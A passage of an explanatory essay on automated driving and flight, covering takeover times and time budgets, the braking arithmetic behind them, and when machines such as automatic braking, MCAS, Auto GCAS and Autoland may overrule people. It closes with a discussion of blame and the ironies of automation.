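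Engineers can also look for hazards before anyone drives. In one method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, they list the commands that pass between the parts of a system and ask how each could cause harm. A car might fail to issue a takeover request, issue one for no reason, issue it too late or cancel it too soon. Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, analyzed an automated lane-keeping system and found 87 potentially unsafe control actions. Their causes included software faults, sensor limitations and drivers who relied on the system too much. Experimenters can use the list to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often each unsafe action occurs.

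Hazard analysts in the car industry also rate controllability, roughly how likely a driver is to prevent harm when something fails. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, identifies a need to re-examine it for shared control. The rating is easiest to justify for a driver who is already driving, but for one who is writing an email it depends on the kinds of takeover results discussed here.

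### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest meta-analysis of takeover times, pooled 129 studies. Average times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when drivers had no handheld device or visual task, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers also took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or none. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

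The 520 average takeover times in the meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Each is an average over a group, but later writers sometimes treat them as the times of individual takeovers, which makes the spread look smaller than it is. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, warn in their summer school slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), that individual drivers could have taken much longer. They also stress that the meta-analysis covered how fast people took over, not how well.

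Newer reviews pay more attention to the quality of takeovers. Soares and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator experiments and found that urgency, other tasks and the complexity of the scene affected both how quickly drivers took over and how well they controlled the car afterwards. Weaver and DeLucia's review found that a short time budget makes drivers take over faster but tends to make their takeovers worse. Urgency can therefore improve takeover time, the measure experimenters report most often, while making the driving more dangerous. Liang and colleagues' 2026 review compares studies in words and does not calculate new pooled effects.

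Takeover times on real roads look shorter. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers in trials by four manufacturers in California. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds and take the contrast with the meta-analysis as a sign that simulators and real cars give different results. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the people at the wheel in such trials are trained test drivers whose job is to watch the car. They would probably take over faster than an ordinary driver reading a book, even in a simulator.

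### How far the car travels in the meantime

At 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 120 metres during a takeover that lasts 4 seconds. Suppose the car issues its takeover request when it is 7 seconds, or 210 metres, from a stationary lorry. If it keeps its speed until the driver brakes, the deceleration needed to avoid a collision is the speed squared divided by twice the remaining distance.

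| Takeover time | Distance covered | Distance left | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 60 m | 150 m | 3 m/s² |
| 4 s | 120 m | 90 m | 5 m/s² |
| 5 s | 150 m | 60 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 6 s | 180 m | 30 m | 15 m/s² |

A driver who takes over after two seconds can stop about as gently as Britten and Hankey's car did. A driver who takes five seconds needs an emergency stop. A driver who takes six seconds cannot stop in time, even with a second of the nominal budget left, because an ordinary car on a dry road can brake at no more than perhaps 8 to 10 metres per second squared. The driver has more room if the car slows down as soon as it issues the request, and changing lanes may take less distance than stopping if the next lane is free.

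### The average driver and the slow tail

Suppose engineers correctly calculate the time budget up to the last moment at which the driver must be in control, and set it to match the average driver's takeover time. If takeover times spread evenly on both sides of the average, half of all drivers will need more time than they have.

Real takeover times have a right-skewed distribution, meaning that most drivers take over quickly and a few take far longer. For example, ten imaginary drivers might need 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.5, 5.0 and 9.0 seconds. Their average is 3.3 seconds, which doesn't show how long the slowest driver takes. A time budget of that length would be too short for three of the drivers. Even a five-second budget would be too short for the slowest, who needs another four seconds, or another 120 metres at motorway speed.

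Small experiments can easily miss the slowest drivers. If one driver in a hundred is too slow to take over in the time allowed, an experiment with 30 drivers has about a 74 per cent chance of including none of them. On the road, the same time limit would be too short in 10,000 of every million takeovers. In the meta-analysis, average takeover times and their spread rose together, so conditions that slow the typical driver by a second may slow the slowest by several.

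### Should every driver get the same budget?

Researchers have recommended giving drivers a fixed time to take over, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Experiments most often use seven seconds, a choice made popular by Gold and colleagues (2013), although they found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation after seven seconds. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds on the road. At 30 metres per second, the car must therefore detect a problem 300 metres ahead. This is easy when the problem is the end of a motorway, but often impossible when it is a fallen load.

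A longer budget isn't always better. If drivers look up and see nothing wrong, they may take the request for a false alarm and go back to what they were doing. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline. They propose that the car should calculate a budget for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time for the manoeuvre after taking control and allows for errors in the predicted takeover time. Liang and colleagues use the time budgets recommended in earlier studies to calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. With that buffer, a driver predicted to need 4 seconds to take over would get 10. The method suits hazards that the car can predict. When a vehicle ahead suddenly stops, the physical situation sets the time budget, and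 the car needs to brake by itself.

Liang tested buffers with the same 57 drivers. The nine test situations combined three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory task, and drivers always had seven seconds to take over. Nobody crashed. In heavier traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Drivers with buffers of five to six seconds did best on most measures, and Liang concludes that this is about the right length.

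The experiment can't quite support that conclusion. Every time budget was seven seconds, and the buffer was whatever the driver had not used, so a driver with a buffer of five to six seconds had taken over within one to two seconds. The result may mean that people drive better when they have more time left, or that quick drivers in easy situations also drive well. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give slow drivers longer budgets and see whether they improve. In their review, Liang and colleagues recommend experiments like this, with budgets ranging from very short to excessively long.

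The car has to predict how long the driver will need to take control before it issues a takeover request. Steering and pedal sensors can show whether the driver's hands and feet are in place, and cameras can track the driver's eyes, although poor light or sunglasses may prevent this. Heart rate and similar signals could reveal mental load but are noisy.

*Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the car look up similar past takeovers. The software would compare the driver, the driver's other task, the traffic and the situation with stored cases, then reuse the time budget from the similar case that went best. If the result was poor, it would correct the stored budget. For example, if it reused a 7-second budget from a driver who had taken 2.5 seconds, and the new driver took 4, it would store 8.5 seconds.

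Mostafavi and colleagues are still validating the method. Their scoring counts a short takeover time as good performance, so the software will tend to copy time budgets from quick drivers, which is a weakness for slow ones. When it finds no similar case, it defaults to four seconds, which they call conservative. At 30 metres per second, a driver given four seconds to take over and stop before an obstacle would have to start braking within about 2.1 seconds, which is less than the average takeover time in the meta-analysis.

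### What driving assessors would look for

Before licensing authorities can examine people on takeovers, they will have to decide what a competent takeover looks like. Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked eight assessors from the Dutch driving test organisation, who normally train examiners, to act as users of an automated lane-keeping system. Each sat in the back of a converted Renault with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen, while a professional driver controlled the car from behind a partition. Over a week in November 2024, the driver looked for traffic jams on Dutch roads and the assessors said aloud what they were thinking.

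They received 88 takeover requests, 34 of them urgent, and took over another 43 times without being asked. The researchers used a language model to find themes in the transcripts, checked its quotations against the recordings, and got broadly similar themes from other models. From these they propose that an examiner should check whether a candidate:

- looks all round the car before steering or braking;
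- works out, or at least looks for, the reason for the request;
- takes over unprompted when the system is disrupting other traffic;
- confirms whether the person or the car is now driving.

Several of these criteria conflict with the measures that experimenters use. A candidate who checks both mirrors and the blind spot before touching the brake will have a longer takeover time than one who doesn't. In a traffic jam the check is worth the delay, but at 30 metres per second the car travels another 30 metres for every second of delay, and a driver heading for a stationary lorry should probably brake first. Most of the assessors' 43 voluntary takeovers might count as needless if safety were the only criterion. The assessors had other reasons, such as closing a gap that was annoying the drivers behind, and they would want a good candidate to do the same.

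The assessors also kept watching the road while the system drove, although level 3 allows a driver to look away. One of them attributed this to the habits of the job, and another doubted that ordinary drivers would check their mirrors as often. Their behaviour is better evidence of what examiners would like to see than of what most owners will do. The set-up was also limited because the assessors took over by pressing two buttons and never had to steer the car afterwards, and because the experimenters differed in how readily they issued requests.

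A Dutch driving test lasts about half an hour, which leaves room for only a few minutes of automated driving. In that time, an examiner could see whether a candidate responds properly to one or two takeover requests. Boredom and misplaced trust take longer to develop, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest addressing them mainly in driver training.

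## When the machine may overrule the person

In takeover tests, some drivers need more time to take control than the situation allows, and planning for a longer warning doesn't help when the danger appears only a second ahead. Engineers therefore let some machines act without waiting for the person, or even against the person's command.

The case for letting a machine overrule a person is strongest when the person has too little time to act, cannot act, or is about to cause harm. For example, a child may run out just ahead of a car, a fighter pilot may faint in a hard turn, or a driver may start to pull out in front of an unseen motorcycle. The machine overrides nobody when it acts for the unconscious pilot, who is giving no command, but when it stops the driver from pulling out, it replaces a command the driver is still giving. It therefore has to be right about the road when the driver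 is wrong.

### How likely the danger has to be

Suppose a car's software detects what may be a pedestrian, and the driver has not braked. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, L1 the loss from not acting if it is, and L2 the loss from acting needlessly. Acting has the lower expected loss if

q·L1 > (1 − q)·L2

which is the same as q > L2/(L1 + L2). If L1 is 20 times L2, q need only exceed 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The car should then brake even though there is probably nobody there. In the off-switch example, the good and bad outcomes were equally large, so a machine needed much more confidence before ignoring a person.

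This rule assumes that the person would do nothing. If the person has a chance r of avoiding the danger unaided, the expected loss from not acting shrinks to (1 − r)·L1, and the machine needs stronger evidence. With L1 still 20 times L2, the threshold rises as follows:

| Chance that the person avoids the danger unaided | Probability of danger needed to justify acting |
|---|---|
| 0 (for example, an unconscious driver) | 5% |
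| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 99% | 83% |

A machine's faster reactions are therefore a weak reason to overrule someone who is already dealing with the problem.

L2 is also easy to underestimate. Among alarms that barely pass the 5 per cent threshold, about 20 will be false for each real one. Drivers who had experienced 20 needless emergency stops would probably switch the system off, so it would not brake when a pedestrian did step out.

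### Warning, braking and blocking

A machine could warn the person instead of overriding them. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares warning with acting, and challenges the principle that the human must always have final authority. It considers a driver who fails to do something necessary, such as braking for a vehicle that is slowing sharply, and one who does something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster vehicle is approaching.

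In the braking case, a warning prevents an accident only if the computer recognises the danger, recognises that the driver is not braking, and gets a response:

P(warning works) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

Automatic braking removes the last factor. If the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, a warning prevents 75 per cent of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent. No probability can exceed 1, so in this model automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning.

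Automatic warnings and automatic braking produce false alarms equally often, but needless braking is worse because the vehicle behind may hit the car. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data. Waiting suits braking better than warnings, since a late warning leaves the driver too little time to respond.

In the lane-changing case, Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two ways of blocking the driver. Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. Under soft protection, the wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it. Hard protection prevents more accidents because it works even if the driver persists. If the computer is wrong, however, hard protection prevents a safe lane change that the driver could still make under soft protection by steering harder.

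Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that safety sometimes requires the machine to take authority on its own initiative, though drivers may not welcome this. In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist being stopped from doing something they want to do. They propose letting the person take back authority, as soft protection does.

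### What a biased sensor does to the argument

Inagaki and Sheridan allow for computer errors, but they give each kind of error a fixed probability. Their argument fails when a sensor has jammed or slipped out of alignment, because the sensor then makes the same error at every check.

Suppose danger is present at one check in 1,000, and the machine detects 95 per cent of dangers and raises a false alarm at one safe check in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance of danger is about 49 per cent, far above the 5 per cent threshold, so the machine should intervene. If the sensor jams at a reading that indicates danger, the alarm sounds at every check, and the chance of danger is only one in 1,000. The machine should then not intervene, but software that has not detected the fault will keep intervening as if the chance were 49 per cent.

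If a person repeatedly undoes the machine's action, that is evidence that the machine is wrong, and hard protection discards it. A second sensor can also reveal the fault, as long as it does not fail in the same way.

### Airliner limits that hold and limits that yield

The flight protections in Rammert's Airbus example are hard protections. In normal operation, an Airbus A320's computers do not let the pilot bank beyond 67 degrees, raise the nose above 30 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. They also keep the wing below the angle at which it would stall. Some equipment failures remove these limits. On Boeing's 777, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

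An Airbus pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling. Supporters of Boeing's approach reply that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 pulled about 5 g, twice the design limit, to escape a dive over the Pacific. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. But limits like Airbus's might have prevented the dive.

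Hard limits also depend on the sensors. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao froze in nearly the same position. These sensors measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Because the frozen sensors agreed, the computers rejected the third sensor's correct reading. The stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off.

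The pilots had to keep pulling on the stick until they switched off one of the units that supply air data, which removed the protection. European regulators later told crews to turn off two of the three units if the same thing happened. The pilots could disable the hard limit, but they had to work out how, and the aircraft was high enough to give them time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crews had much less altitude. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together, the crashes killed 346 people.

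Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It took its angle-of-attack reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the reading from the sensor MCAS used jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the other sensor read about 15.

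The crew could oppose MCAS in several ways:

- **Pulling back on the control column:** On earlier 737s, this stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled that cut-off while MCAS was operating.
- **Pressing the trim switches on the column:** This moved the stabiliser back and interrupted MCAS, but MCAS could start again five seconds later.
- **Using two cut-out switches between the seats:** These disconnected MCAS for good, but they also disconnected the electric trim that the pilots used. The crew then had to turn a wheel by hand.

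The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches before handing control to the first officer, who used them less. Neither pilot used the cut-out switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The false reading also set off a stall warning and produced conflicting speeds and altitudes. The fault came and went, so it did not look like the continuous movement that pilots had learned to recognise as runaway trim.

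The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. They used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still near take-off power, and the air pressed so hard on the tail that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently restored the electric power so they could trim the nose up, and MCAS pushed it down again.

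The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. Recovery was possible, but Boeing's safety assessment had relied on ordinary crews responding correctly within a few seconds. A US congressional inquiry found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

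The pilots therefore had the authority to disconnect MCAS throughout, but their ability to do so depended on diagnosing the fault quickly and being able to fly the aircraft afterwards. The loss comparison also supports MCAS much less than it supports automatic braking. Pushing the nose down needlessly near the ground can destroy the aircraft, so L2 was at least as large as L1. MCAS should have acted only if the danger was more likely than not, and one unchecked sensor was not enough to establish that.

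Boeing's redesign deals with several of these faults. The software now compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree by more than a set amount. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

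The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters has even more power over the aircraft and a much better record. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

Collision avoidance systems before Auto GCAS only gave warnings. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that these systems were prone to false alarms, which reduced trust, and that a disoriented or unconscious pilot could not respond properly to the warnings. Yet Shapiro, writing for the Air Force in *Point of Recovery*, reports that Auto GCAS must first avoid harming the pilot or aircraft, then avoid interfering with the pilot's flying, and only then prevent collisions.

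To meet the second requirement, engineers had to find out how late a pilot would choose to pull up. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort and rated their anxiety. Based on these flights, the engineers set the system to act 1.5 seconds before a recovery could no longer clear the ground. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that pilots said the system did not act sooner than they would have done. A pilot who has not pulled up by then is unlikely to do so in time, so the loss comparison most favours the machine at that point.

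In one of the saves that Shapiro describes, a student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor radioed him repeatedly to recover. The aircraft was less than four seconds from the ground when it rolled itself upright and climbed. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, describing what appears to be the same flight, adds that the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

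Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli business gave the same totals in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

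These saves are unusually good evidence, because a diving aircraft whose pilot is unconscious will almost certainly crash. But the total does not include needless pull-ups. In tests, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560. That result is better evidence that the manoeuvre is reliable than that the system correctly decides when to start it.

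Pilots can override the system or switch it off during a flight. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as the system gets closer to acting, so the pilot can see an intervention coming.

A drawback of the arrowheads is that pilots could use them to judge how low they can fly. Three of the 15 test pilots in Koltai and colleagues' study said having Auto GCAS would change the way they flew, and one pilot reported flying lower more comfortably with it. Most of the 15 would accept a machine that acts first and informs them afterwards, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. However, these pilots had worked on the system's development and testing, so ordinary pilots may be less favourable. Several thought Auto GCAS would be useful for their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves.

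### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the same idea to far more people. If a car is about to hit something and the driver has not braked enough, the software warns the driver if there is time, then brakes. US data support Inagaki and Sheridan's ranking of action above warning. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with a collision warning alone ran into the vehicle in front 27 per cent less often than similar cars without one. With automatic braking as well, the reduction was 50 per cent.

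Drivers can usually cancel automatic emergency braking. UN Regulation 152, which covers these systems in cars, requires a way to interrupt the braking, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor. Tesla's owner's manuals say drivers can cancel it by accelerating hard, turning the wheel sharply, or pressing and releasing the brake. Each action could mean that the driver has seen the danger and has a better plan, such as steering round it.

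A hard press on the accelerator could also mean that the driver has mistaken it for the brake. Software that always obeys the pedal would not correct this mistake, but drivers still need to be able to use the accelerator to override a car that has braked for a shadow on a motorway. Engineers can partly distinguish the two cases by having the software check the car's speed and what is ahead. A driver who floors the accelerator while facing a wall in a car park has probably made a mistake, and holding the car still for a moment does little harm there.

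### Landing without a pilot

In light aircraft, Garmin's Autoland can now take over the rest of a flight. It chooses an airport, tells air traffic control what it is doing, and lands the aircraft. It can start by itself or when anyone on board presses a button, and a pilot who is able to fly can cancel it with the autopilot's disconnect button. More than 2,500 aircraft carry the system (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). In September 2026, the FAA and its European counterpart approved an emergency landing system for the PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

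If the only pilot has collapsed, the case for giving the machine authority is about as strong as it can be. No one is giving conflicting commands, and passengers who cannot fly have little to lose by letting the machine try.

Daleo counts only one real activation of Autoland by October 2026. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland started automatically, announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft near Denver. But the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fit to fly. They had left the system on because they faced mountains, icing and a fault whose cause they did not know.

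The flight is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in difficult conditions. It also shows that the system can wrongly classify capable pilots as incapacitated, as it did with the two on board. The mistake did no harm because they could monitor the system and take back control at any time.

### The guardian angel in the car

A German research project called KoFFI, led by the engineering company Bosch, considered giving cars a broader power to overrule drivers. *Designing a Guardian Angel*, by Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, tested how people would react. Twenty-four people from Bosch and a nearby university drove two routes in a simulator. On one, a police car sped across a junction just as the participant pulled out, and the participant's car braked and swerved slightly to avoid it. On the other, the participant was busy with a phone and missed a turning, so the car braked hard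 and took the turning itself. During the interventions, half of the participants heard beeps and half heard a spoken explanation.

After the near-collision, 23 of the 24 participants wanted such a safety function in their own car. The other believed he had the situation under control. Opinions on the missed turning were mixed. One participant liked the help because he often got lost, while another disliked being made to feel there was an emergency. Participants also resisted the car more at the turning, by steering against it or using the pedals. This fits the loss comparison, since missing a turning loses a few minutes, while braking hard to avoid missing it could cause a crash.

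Later, the researchers asked in general terms whether participants would hand over control in critical situations. Eight were willing, ten said it would depend, and six preferred to drive without automation. Maurer and colleagues see this as a sign of unsettled opinions. But these answers may be compatible with the earlier ones, which concerned a function that had just worked perfectly rather than machines that might fail. Fourteen participants said they would stop using such technology after it behaved erratically, and only two said they would continue.

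The videos showed that most participants kept their foot on the accelerator while the car was braking during the near-collision. If any pressure on that pedal had cancelled the intervention, they would have cancelled an action that nearly all of them wanted. Designers therefore have to make the override depend on a change in what the driver is doing, such as a sudden harder press, rather than on steady pressure. Some participants were also unsure afterwards whether they could drive again, so the car has to make clear when it has returned control.

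All but one participant wanted a warning before the car took over, but an emergency may leave no time for one. It is easier to explain the intervention during or after it, and participants mostly preferred speech to beeps. An explanation does not always persuade the driver, though, and one accused the car of lying when it told him it had overruled him to prevent an accident.

The KoFFI project gave the car a narrow power to overrule the driver. The driver can reject any manoeuvre the car suggests, but a "guardian angel" function stops the car when an accident is imminent, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Safely on the road as a man-machine team*. In the project's simulator, eight out of ten drivers broke off an overtaking manoeuvre in fog when the car gave no explanation, although its radar could see further than they could. Under the project's rule, they may do this even if the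 car was correct. They lose little by staying behind a tractor, and drivers who can't see the road have some reason to be cautious.

### When the cases support machine authority

The systems with good records differ from MCAS less in how much power they have than in when they use it and what happens if they are wrong. They support letting a machine overrule a person under these conditions:

- The person is very unlikely to prevent the harm in the time left.
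- Acting needlessly would do much less harm than failing to act.
- Independent sources of evidence agree that the danger is real, and the machine stands back when they conflict.
- The intervention is no longer or stronger than the danger requires, and the machine does not keep repeating it against someone who resists.
- A person who is able to act can cancel the intervention with a movement that comes naturally, and can manage the vehicle afterwards.

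The last condition matters most when the machine may go on acting for minutes, as MCAS did, and less when the intervention is so short that there is hardly time to cancel it. A car moving at walking pace that is about to hit someone could reasonably ignore the accelerator for a second, then obey the driver if they release the pedal and press it again.

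## Whether shared control dilutes human control

A car that ignores the accelerator for a second openly takes a decision away from the driver. Most systems let the driver override them at any moment, but some critics think these systems weaken human control too, in a way that is harder to notice. Their argument has four premises:

1. The machine takes over decisions that a person used to make.
2. The person therefore loses skill, attention or information.
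3. The person keeps the right to override the machine but can no longer use it well.
4. The person remains responsible for the result.

If all four premises are true, the person's control shrinks while their responsibility stays the same. This would break the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority and authority should not exceed ability, because only ability has fallen. Each premise can be false independently of the others, and some fit certain kinds of system much better than others.

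### Which decisions the machine takes over

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) starts from the traffic psychologist John Michon's three levels of control: strategic (destination and route), tactical (manoeuvres) and operational (wheel and pedals). A level 2 car takes over most operational control while the driver supervises. A robotaxi also takes over tactical control and leaves the passenger to choose the destination.

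The first premise is true of both vehicles, but less true of shared control in the strict sense. When a lane-keeping assistant supplies only part of the steering force, the driver still steers, and no decision passes wholly to the machine.

Machines also make some decisions that no person ever made. Electronic stability control, for example, can brake one wheel at a time, which a driver with a single brake pedal cannot do. The driver loses no practice when the system does this, so the rest of the argument applies only to tasks people would otherwise do themselves.

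### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic case for the second premise in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which is mainly about people who run industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. They then leave the operators whatever the designers couldn't automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this can be harder than the old job, for three reasons:

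- **Skill:** Operators who seldom control the plant by hand get out of practice. But they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual.
- **Attention:** Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
- **Information:** People who have been controlling a process know its present state and what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge noted that operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A driver taking over from a level 3 car may have ten seconds.

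A better machine can make these problems worse, because its operators get less practice and see fewer failures that would keep them alert. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

In *Digitale Transformation und öffentliche Sicherheit*, the sociologist Johannes Weyer (2017) points out that people in control rooms often work far from the events they manage and depend on a digital picture of them. If they also don't know which mode the system is in, they may be unable to manage an emergency effectively.

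Air France Flight 447 is an example of lost skill and information. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, and the sensors recovered within about a minute. But the crew pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, did not recognise the stall, and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots at the controls had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

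This was traded control, in which the pilots went from supervising to flying in an instant. Continuous shared control gives people less reason to disengage. In the experiment by George and colleagues, drivers who steered together with the software reacted to its failures sooner than those under traded control. But each person drove for only about 14 minutes in the main trials, and drivers who supply a fifth of the steering force for years might still lose some of their ability to steer without help.

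### When the right to override comes too late

The third premise depends mostly on how much time the person has. The takeover experiments and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that a person may have the authority to intervene but too little time to use it well.

The argument that shared control dilutes human control is strongest where a designer relies on a person to correct fast errors after long inactivity. A passenger who decides halfway through a journey to visit a friend doesn't face this difficulty, because the car can take a minute to change its route and still do what they asked. Automation can therefore weaken a person's control over the next two seconds while leaving their control over the journey intact.

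### Blame for the nearest person

The fourth premise resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and its makers. Flight 447 is one of Elish's cases, because public accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had changed their work.

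A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits the metaphor. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but failed to predict her path, and Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so some of the blame was for the driver's own conduct.

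In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether the public blames drivers less when those drivers are less able to intervene. Each of 250 driving-licence holders recruited online read one of five versions of a story about a driver called Robyn. Robyn's car has driven itself successfully for a long time when it meets a situation it cannot handle and tells Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

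In one version, Robyn had been watching the road. In two others, Robyn had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news. In the last two, Robyn's mind had wandered to dinner or to holiday plans. Participants rated Robyn's awareness of the situation and ability to take control, then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were, all on scales from 0 to 100. After the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks, 238 people remained.

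The regression equations that Beckers and colleagues report imply these average ratings:

| Robyn's state before the crash | Awareness | Ability to take control |
|---|---|---|
| Paying attention | 81 | 75 |
| Briefly distracted | 38 | 45 |
| Distracted for longer | 31 | 37 |

Participants understood that distraction made the driver, Robyn, less able to take control, but they held distracted drivers more responsible than attentive ones. In the model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below. Each point of lost ability reduced the driver's blame by an estimated 0.07 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even at the upper end of the 99 per cent confidence interval, a 40-point loss of ability would reduce the blame by only about nine points.

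Beckers and colleagues see a gap between this blame and what drivers can reasonably do. But low ability isn't always an excuse. People blame drunk drivers for impairing themselves, and could reasonably blame a driver who starts looking for a podcast for the same reason. It is harder to blame drivers whose minds wander, because they don't decide to let that happen and long periods of supervision encourage it. Participants nevertheless blamed drivers about equally for both kinds of distraction.

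In their comments, many participants argued that Robyn had chosen to use the car and so had accepted the duty to supervise it, which may explain their responses. Participants had read nothing about how difficult such supervision is, and about four fifths of those recruited had rarely or never driven a partially automated vehicle. The published descriptions give the length of both the shorter and the longer daydream as "a few seconds". If participants read that wording, the study provides little evidence about whether longer distraction matters.

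Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people shifted the blame to the car or its manufacturer when the driver had no means of override. A steering wheel may therefore lead people to blame the driver even when the driver could not have used it in time to prevent the crash. This research is the best evidence for the fourth premise, though it concerns public opinion about imagined crashes. The jury in Benavides v. Tesla, which had heard detailed evidence about the car, assigned the manufacturer a third of the responsibility.

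Lawmakers can also change who is responsible without changing the car. If the law held manufacturers responsible for crashes during automated driving, the driver might still have lost some control, but would no longer be responsible for what the machine did.

### Gaining control by giving up tasks

Even if the first three premises are true, a person may get what they want more often with the machine than without it. Suppose a driver steering by hand drifts out of the lane once every 1,000 hours. A lane-keeping system makes the same mistake once every 5,000 hours, and the driver catches half of its mistakes, so the car leaves the lane once every 10,000 hours. If the driver becomes so inattentive that they catch none, the car leaves the lane once every 5,000 hours. The driver has lost the power to correct the machine, but the car still leaves the lane only a fifth as often as it did when they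 steered by hand.

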